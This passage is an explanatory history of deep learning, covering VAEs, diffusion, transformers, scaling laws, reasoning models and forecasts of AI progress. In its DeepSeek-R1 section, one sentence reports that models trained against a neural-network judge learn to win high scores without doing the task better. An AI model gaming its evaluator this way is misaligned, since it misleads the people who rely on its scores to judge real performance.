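The first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs the picture. If the decoder's outputs are normal distributions of fixed width, it amounts to minus the squared error, apart from constants. The second term has a simple formula for each code dimension:

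distance = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

For a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the distance is ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.82. The off-centre mean contributes about 0.5 and the narrowness of the distribution about 0.32. Placing the 3s at 40, as in the earlier example, would give a distance of at least 800. An encoder that always gave a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 would have a distance of 0, but its codes would contain no information about the picture. Training therefore moves a dimension away from the standard normal only as far as the improvement in reconstruction outweighs the added distance.

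### The reparameterisation trick

Backpropagation needs a slope for every step between a weight and the loss, but drawing the code at random doesn't provide one. Suppose a random number generator, set to a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, returns 1.4. The program has no formula for how 1.4 would have changed with a slightly different mean, so the gradient can't pass from the code back to the encoder.

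The solution is to draw a separate random number, ε, from the standard normal and calculate

*z* = μ + σε

If ε is 0.8, the code is again 1.4. But now raising μ by 0.1 raises the code by 0.1, and raising σ by 0.1 raises it by 0.08. The slopes are 1 and 0.8, and backpropagation can use them to continue into the encoder.

An older method could already estimate the encoder's gradient without this trick. It makes codes that gave a low loss more likely and codes that gave a high loss less likely, without using the slope of the loss with respect to the code. Kingma and Welling considered it too noisy to be practical. For example, if the loss is *z*² and the mean and standard deviation are again 1 and 0.5, the true slope with respect to the mean is 2. Estimates from single draws have a standard deviation of 1 with the trick and about 4.7 without it, so the older method needs about 22 times as many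 draws for the same accuracy. Rezende and colleagues also say that the older method's noise grows with the number of random variables, while their own method's noise stays bounded.

### The first pictures

Kingma and Welling generated handwritten digits and small pictures of a face. They compared their method with wake-sleep, a 1995 method that also trains an encoder and a decoder, and found that theirs learned faster and reached a better value of the lower bound in every test. Training took only 20 to 40 minutes per million examples on an ordinary processor.

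Rezende and colleagues also generated small photographs of objects and 8 × 8-pixel patches of colour photographs. Their model could fill in digits with 80% of the pixels missing, though it sometimes turned a 9 into a 7. It scored 86.6 on a test of how much probability a model gives to unseen digits, where lower scores are better. That was much better than factor analysis, a classical statistical method, which scored 106.0, but slightly worse than the best neural network in the comparison, which scored about 84.6.

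VAEs became known for blurry images. One cause is squared error, which is lowest on average when the decoder outputs the mean of the possible pixel values. If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1) given the code, predicting either one gives an average squared error of 0.5, while predicting grey (0.5) gives 0.25. When the code doesn't specify exactly where an edge lies, the decoder therefore minimizes its error by blurring the edge.

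### Adversarial networks and diffusion models

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, train two networks together. The generator turns random numbers into pictures, and the second network learns to tell those pictures from real ones. Backpropagation through the second network shows how to change the generator so that its pictures pass as real more often. GANs have no encoder, and the generator isn't trained to copy particular pictures. Its pictures are sharp because the second network can easily detect smeared edges, and it makes each one in a single pass. But the two networks are hard to keep in balance, and the generator may produce only some of the kinds of picture in its training data. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues judged in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) that GANs' good results were mostly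 limited to data without much variety, but they still ranked GAN pictures above those of VAEs.

Diffusion models, proposed in 2015 and made competitive in 2020, learn to remove noise. During training, the program adds a random amount of noise to a real picture, and a network learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over hundreds of steps. The loss is again a squared error, but each step determines only a little of the picture, and later steps can add detail that fits what is already there. Training is stable, and the model captures the variety of the data well. The loss is also a reweighted version of the VAE's lower bound, so diffusion models still use a form of the 2013 objective. They were slow to train and to run, however. According to Rombach and colleagues, training the strongest ones took the equivalent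 of 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor, and generating 50,000 pictures took about five days, or nearly nine seconds each.

### The autoencoder as a compressor

Rombach and colleagues reduced this computation by running diffusion on codes instead of pixels, a method called latent diffusion. They first trained an autoencoder, then trained a diffusion model on its codes. To make a picture, the diffusion model generates a code in many steps that each take little computation, and the decoder turns the code into pixels in one pass. In their text-to-image model, the autoencoder shrank a 256 × 256 picture with three colour values per pixel (196,608 numbers) to a 32 × 32 grid with four values per cell (4,096 numbers).

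The autoencoder no longer had to be a good generator, because the diffusion model learned which codes were realistic. Rombach and colleagues therefore kept only a slight penalty for distance from the standard normal, to stop the codes from spreading too widely. To prevent blur, they trained the autoencoder against a second network, as in a GAN, and added a loss that compares pictures by the features an image-recognition network extracts from them.

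They measured the results mainly by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of such features in real and generated pictures; lower is better. When filling in missing parts of pictures, a model working on pixels took 20.7 hours per pass through the data, and one of equal size working on codes took 7.7 hours. After six passes, the pixel model had an FID of 24.7 and the code model had an FID of 15.2.

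On ImageNet the gap was much larger, 38 points after two million training steps. Much of that gap arose because the model working on codes processed 64 pictures per step on the same graphics processor, while the pixel model processed only 7. But compressing each side of the picture by a factor of 32 lost too much detail.

Stable Diffusion brought this design to the public in August 2022. It made pictures from written descriptions and could run on a good home computer. According to *CrossFlow* (2026), later systems such as SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX also use latent diffusion. Video generators compress in time as well as space. The VAE of Wan2.1, a Chinese video model, does this, and *Representations Before Pixels* (2026) uses that VAE to predict future frames.

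### Replacing the VAE, 2025 to 2026

A VAE learns codes from which it can rebuild pictures, but those codes aren't necessarily easy for a diffusion model to learn. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the VAE's encoder with DINOv2, a network Meta had already trained to represent the content of pictures. They left DINOv2 unchanged and trained only a decoder for its codes. A simple classifier could name the object in a picture from DINOv2's codes 84.5% of the time, compared with about 8% for the codes of Stable Diffusion's VAE.

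DINOv2's codes contain 256 × 768 = 196,608 numbers, exactly as many as the picture itself, so their benefit cannot come from compression. It doesn't come from having so many numbers either, because Zheng and colleagues obtained an FID of 4.28 on the codes and 51.09 on raw pixels with the same kind of network and equally long training.

The replacement did not work at first. The standard diffusion recipe gave an FID of 23.08, worse than the 7.13 with the VAE. Adding more noise to suit the larger codes lowered it to 4.81. The rest of the improvement came from training the decoder on slightly noisy codes. The decoder had learned only from the exact codes of real pictures, so it handled small deviations badly. Ordinary autoencoders have the same weakness, which VAEs avoid because their codes are random.

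Singh, Zheng and colleagues improved the method in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) by combining several of the encoder's layers and using its features to help train the diffusion network. The last column of their ImageNet comparison shows results with guidance, which improves pictures by steering each step away from a weaker model's prediction.

| Codes | Passes through the data to reach an FID of 2 without guidance | Final FID with guidance |
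|---|---|---|
| VAE, fixed (SiT) | more than 800 | 2.12 |
| VAE, adjusted along with the diffusion model (REPA-E) | 480 | 1.12 |
| DINOv2, 2025 | 177 | 1.13 |
| DINOv3, 2026 | 35 | 1.06 |

The new codes made training much faster but barely improved the final score over the best VAE-based method. The same was true of generating pictures from text. On GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their descriptions, Singh and colleagues' method scored 62.4 after initial training, compared with 41.7 for the VAE from FLUX. After further training on a small, high-quality set, the scores rose to 82.7 and 78.3.

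The advantage also held in larger models. In *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2026), Tong, Zheng and colleagues found that a model trained on representation codes learned four times as fast as one trained on FLUX's VAE codes, as measured by GenEval. Models trained on representation codes were ahead at every size from 0.5 to 9.8 billion parameters. But FLUX's VAE reproduced pictures more faithfully, especially pictures of text. These three studies come from overlapping teams, though others have found similar gains. *VideoRAE* (2026) reports that video generators learned about five times as fast with codes from a pretrained video encoder.

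Another option is to train a model on VAE codes first and switch to pixels late in training. Jiang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that this worked better than training on pixels from the start, which stayed behind training on codes even with more than 20 billion training pairs. The models that switched matched the original code-based models in quality and made pictures 3.2 to 4.8 times as fast, partly because they no longer needed the VAE's decoder. In August 2026, latent diffusion was still the standard method for large text-to-image systems.

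### Why nobody could have scored it in 2013

Kingma and Welling suggested using their method for recognition, removing noise, representing data and visualisation, and mentioned coding only in passing. Rezende and colleagues stressed simulation, filling in missing data and visualisation. Neither paper proposed compressing pictures for another generator, which is how the VAE later reached millions of people. Practical diffusion models, which made this use so valuable, were still about six years away. An expert judging the VAE in 2014 would have seen a neat solution to a statistical problem, with average test scores and small pictures, and could reasonably have rated it below GANs.

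It is hard to say how much credit the VAE deserves for latent diffusion. Rombach and colleagues also tested an autoencoder that replaced the normal distribution with a finite list of learned codes. It did about as well at filling in missing parts of images, with an FID of 15.0 compared with 15.2 for the VAE. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from compression, which ordinary autoencoders already offered in the 1980s. Anyone who counts the VAE as one insight in a list of AI breakthroughs has to decide whether to credit the new objective of 2013 or the much older idea of learning a compact code.

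## Transformers and scaling, 1997 to today

The image generators of 2022 used a second network, a transformer, to process typed descriptions. Nearly all of today's language models are also transformers. Before transformers, the usual network for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory).

### How an LSTM remembers

A recurrent network processes one token at a time and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, as its memory of the text so far. At each step it calculates a new state from the old one and the next token. Vanishing gradients make it hard for such a network to learn from early tokens.

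Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, proposed a memory cell that passes its value on to the next step with a weight of exactly 1. The slope from step to step is then also 1, so the gradient survives. (ResNet's shortcuts later used much the same idea.) But every new token would disturb a plain cell of this kind, so they added gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates at each step and multiplies signals by. The modern version has three:

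new cell = forget gate × old cell + input gate × new content

output = output gate × squashed cell

Suppose a network has to predict the next word after "The keys on the table". The word should be "are" rather than "is", so one cell stores +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one.

| Word read | New content | Input gate | Forget gate | Cell | Output gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
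| keys | +1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| on | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| table | −1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 |

The closed input gate stops the singular "table" from overwriting the plural "keys", and the open output gate makes the stored value available just before the verb. A forget gate of 0 would then clear the cell for the next subject. Training sets these values, which in practice are rarely exactly 0 or 1. The original LSTM had no forget gate; according to *xLSTM* (2024), Gers and colleagues added it in 2000.

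LSTMs learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart in artificial tests. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also found that several earlier tests of long memory were too easy to be good evidence of it, because guessing weights at random solved them faster than the published methods did.

LSTMs became a standard tool for translation, but they can't make full use of a graphics card. The state after token 500 depends on the state after token 499, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps, one after another, no matter how many calculations the hardware can do at once.

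### How attention works

Attention gives a network direct access to every word in a text, so it doesn't have to compress the text into one running memory. Researchers first added attention to recurrent networks. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) then introduced the transformer, which uses attention without the recurrent part.

The network multiplies each word's numbers by three learned grids of weights to get three new lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with every word's key to find out which words are relevant, and then mixes their values accordingly:

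Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*<sup>T</sup> / √*d*) *V*

Each entry of *QK*<sup>T</sup> is the dot product of a query and a key, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. *d* is the number of entries in each key. Softmax turns each score *s* into *e*<sup>*s*</sup> and divides it by the total for that word, so each word's weights add up to 1.

Take the phrase "steep river bank", with made-up numbers. The query for "bank" is (1, 2, 0, 1), and *d* is 4.

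| Word | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| steep | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.090 | (2, 0) |
| river | (2, 1, 0, 2) | 6 | 3 | 0.665 | (4, 0) |
| bank | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.245 | (2, 2) |

The weighted sum of the values is (3.33, 0.49). If the first number stands for landscape and the second for money, "bank" started evenly balanced between its two meanings and is now mostly about landscape. The numbers in a real network don't have such clear labels.

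Without the division by √*d*, "river" would have had a weight of 0.87. Longer lists of numbers give larger dot products, so softmax would put almost all the weight on one word, and the slopes used in gradient descent would be close to zero.

The 2017 transformer ran eight of these calculations in parallel in each layer, so each could pick up a different relation between words. The formula ignores word order, so the program adds a position signal to each word's numbers. When the network generates text, the program also sets the weights of all later words to zero.

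The dot products don't depend on one another, so a graphics card can calculate them all together as a few large matrix multiplications. A layer needs the same number of successive steps for ten words as for a thousand. During training, the network predicts the next token at every position in a text simultaneously, but when it writes, it still produces one token at a time. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so 1,000 tokens require a million comparisons and 2,000 require four million. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists designs such as Mamba, whose computation grows only in proportion to length, as a possible way around this.

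Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on translation from English to German, using BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones. Google's earlier recurrent system had scored 24.6 with about 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP of training. The large transformer scored 28.4 with the same amount of compute, training for three and a half days on eight graphics processors. A smaller one used a seventh of the compute and scored 27.3, which was still better than any earlier system.

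### One model for many tasks

At that time, a new language task usually required a new labelled dataset and another round of training. OpenAI shortened this process with GPT-1 (2018), which first learned to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books and then needed only some extra training for each task.

OpenAI tested GPT-2 (2019) without the extra training for individual tasks. The model had up to 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 8 million web documents. Hanada (2026) explains in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that this could work because some web pages, for example, give a French phrase followed by its English translation, and a model that can translate will predict those pages better. The results were promising but not yet good. GPT-2 correctly answered about 63% of the factual questions in the 1% it was most confident about, but only about 4% of the whole set.

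GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. If a user typed three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, GPT-3 would usually translate the fourth, with no change to the model's weights. A few examples in the prompt could thus replace a labelled dataset and a training run, although specialised models still did better on many tests.

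GPT-3 is weak by today's standards, but with it, better next-token prediction raised scores on translation, arithmetic and question answering together. Earlier successes had been little evidence of progress elsewhere, whether from TD-Gammon to chess or from AlexNet to tables of data. GPT-3 came closer to the generality that Newell, Shaw and Simon had wanted from the General Problem Solver. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a descendant of GPT-3 with further training on human-written answers and human ratings.

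### Loss as a power of compute

OpenAI had evidence that a larger model would be better before it released GPT-3. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with the compute well spent,

loss = (constant / compute)<sup>0.05</sup>

The loss here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over a text. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 0.89. Halving the loss would take 2<sup>20</sup> times the compute, or about a million times as much.

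Small reductions in loss add up over a long text. If the loss falls from 3 to 2.67, the typical probability of the correct token rises only from 5% to 7%, but the probability of a whole 100-token passage increases by a factor of more than a hundred trillion.

The formula fitted the results over about eight powers of ten in compute. Kaplan and colleagues could vary the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 with little effect. The type of network mattered more, since LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones.

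A developer could now train a few small models and estimate the loss of a large one before paying to train it. Chess programmers had a similarly steady curve, but theirs came from decades of finished programs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses, however, that a scaling law describes a particular set of experiments, and its slope can differ in others. A scaling law also predicts only loss, and nobody has a reliable formula for predicting from loss which tasks a model will be able to do.

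### Kaplan's advice and the Chinchilla correction

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, by the same arithmetic as for the digit reader of 1989. A fixed amount of compute can therefore train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion.

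| Increase in compute | Kaplan: parameters | Kaplan: tokens | Hoffmann: parameters | Hoffmann: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | × 5.4 | × 1.9 | × 3.2 | × 3.2 |
| 100 times | × 29 | × 3.5 | × 10 | × 10 |
| 1,000 times | × 155 | × 6.5 | × 32 | × 32 |

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the schedule for the step size, which developers normally reduce during training. A model does best if the reduction ends when training does. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their runs, so a model measured partway through a run looked worse than one whose run was planned to stop there. This made small amounts of data look less effective than they were. Because small amounts of data suit small budgets, the ideal amount of data seemed to grow too slowly with budget. Most of Kaplan and colleagues'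 models were also much smaller than those in the later study.

To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier Gopher had used about the same compute to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher. It also took less compute to run because it was a quarter of the size.

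Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives it from a formula for the loss with *N* parameters and *D* tokens:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

*E* is the part no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for limited model size and limited data. α and β are roughly equal. If they are treated as exactly equal, the best split of the budget between model size and data makes the two penalties equal, so *D*/*N* = (*B*/*A*)<sup>1/α</sup> for any budget. With *B* = 2.85*A* and α = 0.35, the ratio is about 20.

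GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. By the new rule, the same compute would have been better used to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, notes that other groups have also found it best to increase parameters and tokens at roughly the same rate, though one found that better data lowers the ideal ratio of tokens to parameters. Developers now often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a small model with extra training costs less to run.

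### Training on problems with checkable answers

A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so it can do little computation on a hard problem if it must answer at once. Writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, lets it do more. By 2022, researchers knew that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question often improved the answer.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent reasoning model, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to use a long chain of thought well. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports o1's results on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students.

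| Model and method | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, an ordinary model | 12% |
| o1, one answer | 74% |
| o1, most common of 64 answers | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 according to a learned score | 93% |

The last two rows show the effect of using more compute at the time of answering. Making 64 attempts instead of one took about 64 times as much compute and added nine points. OpenAI also reported that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning and for thinking. Game programs such as AlphaGo Zero had long used extra compute in the same way to play better. The gains were uneven, however. ARC Prize, which runs a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, found only modest scores for o1.

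OpenAI did not publish its training method, but *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek's in detail. The researchers made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by training DeepSeek's pretrained language model on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, without showing it worked solutions. They rewarded it only for a correct final answer and for keeping its reasoning separate from that answer. A simple program compared each mathematical answer with the known one and ran code against tests. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and GRPO used the rewards to update the model. Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts.

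R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote. Its answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly went back to check earlier steps, though DeepSeek had not directly rewarded either. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added some human-friendly examples and further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME.

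The method depends on a reliable way to check answers. Guo and colleagues avoided using another neural network to judge the reasoning, because during long training a model learns to get high scores from such a judge without doing the task better. They expected progress to be harder on tasks such as essay writing, where there is no known answer to check against.

### Scale or new ideas

Some researchers see the transformer as the last big idea and attribute nearly all progress since then to scale. Others argue that reasoning training and a long series of smaller changes were also new ideas. Genewein and colleagues support parts of both views. They attribute AI's recent success to scaling, but also say that efficiency improved largely through many small changes and that brute-force search fails on almost any realistic problem without better ways to guide it.

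The move from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is the best evidence that scale makes models more capable. The design and training goal stayed almost the same, but the model grew more than a hundredfold and could do far more. But extra scale helps only a network that can use it. In Kaplan's experiments, larger LSTMs still predicted later tokens in the context less accurately than Transformers did.

Chinchilla beat Gopher with the same compute, so more compute can't explain the difference. A list of technique milestones would leave Chinchilla out, because it contributed a better measurement of how to scale rather than a new method. Such a list would also miss most of the small changes. Since 2017, for example, developers have changed how transformers encode position, moved the normalization step that keeps signals in a stable range, and divided networks into "experts" that run only when needed. Because it uses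 experts, DeepSeek's base model needs only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

Reasoning models are the hardest case to classify. Their ingredients were old, since learning from final outcomes goes back decades and chains of thought were familiar by 2022. Guo and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model already had much of the potential, which favours the scale view. Yet R1-Zero was the same network before and after the new training, which raised its mathematics score fivefold. According to the scaling law, tenfold more pretraining would have cut the loss by 11%, and it seems very unlikely that this alone would have improved mathematics as much. Reasoning models resemble AlexNet, which also combined existing parts at a scale where they finally worked. Reasoning training may or may not count as a new idea, but it deserves much of the credit for the gains.

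The scale view therefore fits 2018 to 2022 better than the years since. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from training after pretraining and from compute used to answer questions, although more pretraining still helps. Genewein and colleagues add that these later training stages have begun to overtake pretraining as the largest use of training compute. In 2023, a forecaster could have extrapolated the loss of the next few models quite well but would have had no reason to expect a jump from 12% to 74% on the AIME.

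## Counting ideas and measuring delays, 2016 to 2026

Like AlexNet, reasoning models combined methods that researchers had known for years. Several people have tried to quantify this pattern. One approach measures how old each ingredient of a breakthrough was, to find out which one had delayed it. Another counts the ideas found so far and estimates how many more a general AI would need.

### Algorithms or datasets

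In *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Edge, 2016), the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross suggested that breakthroughs had mostly depended on data becoming available. He worked out how long the main algorithm and main dataset behind each of six famous results had been available.

| Year | Result | Algorithm | Age in years | Dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
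| 1997 | Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov | NegaScout, a form of alpha-beta search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| 2005 | Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
| 2011 | IBM's Watson winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and elsewhere | 1 |
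| 2014 | GoogLeNet's near-human naming of objects | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| 2015 | DeepMind's Atari player | Q-learning | 23 | A collection of over 50 Atari games | 2 |
| | Average | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

He gives the averages as about 18 years and under 3, and his arithmetic is right. He inferred that the algorithms for future breakthroughs may already be published and lack only a good dataset. If so, building datasets could speed up breakthroughs about tenfold, although funding and career rewards had mostly gone to work on algorithms. Fei-Fei Li's struggle to interest anyone in ImageNet fits that complaint.

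It's reasonable to suspect that the newest ingredient held up a breakthrough, since a breakthrough that needs several ingredients can't happen before the last one arrives. But the ages in the table depend heavily on how Wissner-Gross assigned dates. He describes five of the six algorithms as variants of older ones and dates them by the originals. DeepMind's Atari player was based on Q-learning, but the 2015 version also relied on a copy of its network saved from earlier in training, a feature DeepMind had only just added. Dating the algorithm by that feature would make it brand new.

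He dated some of the datasets the opposite way. Watson's documents count as one year old because IBM used a recent update, although Wikipedia had existed since 2001. Google's text counts as new because Google gathered it that year, as it does every year. A dataset that its owner keeps updating will look new whenever the breakthrough happens. Without these two cases, the averages are 18 years for algorithms and 3.75 years for datasets, which is a smaller but still large gap.

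The table also leaves out compute, which is a bigger problem. Deep Blue depended on its special chips, which were newer than the database of games and mattered far more. The ImageNet contest used the same training pictures for classification in 2012 and 2014, but the winning error rate fell by more than half. That improvement came from better networks and more computing, not from new data.

We also can't tell from six successes how many good datasets appeared with no breakthrough following. And researchers often build a dataset because a method has started to look promising, and such a dataset is partly a result of progress in algorithms.

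AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, came out the year after the essay. It learned from data it generated by playing against itself, so DeepMind had in effect used compute to produce a dataset. This works where a program can check the result, as in Go or mathematics, but much less well for tasks such as recognising dogs.

Wissner-Gross also thought that the algorithms and hardware needed to pass standardised examinations might already exist, so machines could pass them "in a few years" with the right training data. He was roughly right about the timing, since by 2024 o1 could solve 74% of a hard mathematics exam. But he was wrong about what was missing, because o1 descends from the transformer, which nobody had published in 2016, and it needed far more compute than anyone was then using.

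### Whether the delays are shrinking

In order of publication, the seven techniques from heuristic search to transformers took 47, 33, 52, 16, 32, 9 and 5 years to reach their best-known results. The last two delays are the shortest, but that may not mean AI now turns ideas into results much faster than it used to.

Part of this fall is an illusion, because a technique from 2017 can't have a delay of more than nine years by 2026, and one that hasn't yet produced a major result isn't on the list. A list made in 1968 would also have shown only short delays for the newest methods. A fair comparison would measure what share of all the methods published in each period, including the failures, produced a major result within, for example, nine years, but nobody seems to have made one.

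Individual cases are better evidence. ResNet won the ImageNet contest in the year its inventors published it. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 and used it to train R1, released four months after OpenAI's o1. In both cases the necessary data and hardware already existed, whereas convolutional networks were invented before either was available. Delays have probably become shorter for ideas that run well on existing machines, but there is little evidence about ideas that would need different ones.

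### The insight model

The Median Group, a small organisation that studies catastrophic risks, tried to forecast AI progress by counting past insights. For its model, published in 2018 and later revised, the group assumed that AI progresses by accumulating insights, which it defined as advances in understanding that raise capability without using more resources. It compiled a dated list of insights at least as significant as the LSTM and found that they had arrived at a roughly constant rate since 1945. It therefore fitted a straight line to the running total and extended it into the future.

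The line shows how fast insights arrive but not how many a general AI needs. Users could enter their own guess at the share of needed insights already found, or use a Pareto distribution, which allows a real chance that the total is many times larger than the number found so far. In a 2023 review of forecasts, Epoch AI read the model as giving general AI a 4% chance of arriving by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. The model's probability reaches 50% only after the year 3000.

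A simplified reconstruction shows where such low numbers come from. Under a Pareto distribution, the chance that the total is more than *x* times the number already found is 1/*x*<sup>*a*</sup>, where a small *a* makes very large totals likely. By 2019 researchers had been collecting insights for 74 years. After *t* more years at the same rate, they will have (74 + *t*)/74 times as many, so

chance of having them all after *t* more years = 1 − (74 / (74 + *t*))<sup>*a*</sup>

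For 2050, *t* is 31 and 74/105 is 0.705. With *a* at 0.22, the chance is 1 − 0.705<sup>0.22</sup>, or about 7%. This value of *a* comes from fitting the formula to Epoch AI's figures, and the table shows the chance for other values.

| *a* | Median share of insights found by 2019 | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 | Year of even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 7% | about 77,700 |
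| 0.22 | 4% | 3% | 7% | 15% | about 3670 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 7% | 16% | 31% | 2241 |
| 1 | 50% | 13% | 30% | 52% | 2093 |
| 2 | 71% | 24% | 50% | 77% | 2050 |

The second column is the easiest way to interpret *a*. At 0.22, there is an even chance that researchers had found less than about 4% of what they needed. At 1, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so the midpoint is 50%. Someone who finds 4% too pessimistic and chooses 50% instead raises the chance for 2050 from 7% to 30% with the same historical data.

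The number of insights on the list doesn't appear in the formula. A list twice as long would double both the number found and the rate of finding more, and the two cancel. The list contributes only a starting date and the claim that the rate has been steady. Everything else depends on *a*, which the history of AI can't supply because nobody has yet seen a complete set of insights.

This makes the model very similar to one that uses no list. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" method treats the years since the field began as a series of failed attempts and estimates how likely the next attempts are to succeed. Epoch AI reports its estimates as 6%, 11% and 20% for the same three dates, not far from the insight model's.

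### Objections to the list

Epoch AI asked eight of its staff to divide their trust among five such models. The insight model got an average weight of 0.03, compared with 0.28 for Davidson's and 0.50 for a forecast based on compute. Two people gave the insight model 0, and the highest weight anyone gave it was 0.15. These weights are opinions, but there are good reasons to give the insight model a low one.

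Milestones are hard to recognize without hindsight. A list written in 1980 would probably have left out backpropagation, and one written in 2014 might have left out the VAE. The most recent entries are the hardest to judge, so the line is least reliable at its end, where a forecaster most needs to know the slope.

The insights also differ greatly in size. The transformer can count as one idea or several, because researchers had used attention in translation three years earlier. Splitting every insight in two would not change the forecast, which depends only on whether the rate is steady. But if a historian splits recent work more finely than older work, progress will seem to speed up even if the rate was constant.

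The straight line may not continue. Epoch AI notes that discovery could slow if researchers found the easy ideas first, or speed up as investment grows. With *a* at 0.22, halving the rate of insight from 2019 would lower the chance for 2050 from 7% to 4%, and doubling it would raise the chance to 13%. Either change affects the chance less than raising *a* from 0.22 to 1.

The most serious objection is that capability can rise with hardly any new insight. GPT-3 had almost the same design as GPT-2 but could do far more. The Median Group excluded such gains to separate better understanding from bigger machines. This is reasonable for studying ideas, but it is a poor way to forecast AI unless one is sure that some of the missing abilities will not come from scale.

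### Evidence from other algorithms

Discoveries in computer science are better documented outside machine learning. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traces the history of 113 families of algorithms, using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. (Neil Thompson also co-wrote the study of chess ratings and computing power.) A family contains all the algorithms that give exact solutions to the same problem, such as sorting a list. A new algorithm counts as an improvement only if the work it needs in the worst case grows more slowly with the size of the problem than it does for earlier algorithms.

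For example, a simple sorting method takes about *n*² steps to sort *n* items, while a better one takes about *n* log₂ *n*. For a million items, the simple method takes a trillion steps and the better one takes 20 million, making it about 50,000 times as fast. Unlike the Median Group's insights, these improvements are defined clearly enough that two people applying the definition would get the same answer.

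Discovery did slow down. In the 1970s researchers found 23 new families and improved 34% of those already known, and both figures fell in later decades. One example is the problem of building the best possible search tree for looking up stored items. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to time that grows with *n*³, and in the same year Hu and Tucker reduced it to *n* log *n*. Fifty years later, when Sherry and Thompson wrote, no exact method had a better growth rate.

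The slowdown doesn't seem to depend on how one defines the families. In *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft of the study, Sherry and Thompson divided the same sources into 128 families instead of 113. They found 25 new families in the 1970s and improvements to 30% of the known ones. Their counts differed from those in the later version, but they still found a slowdown after the 1970s.

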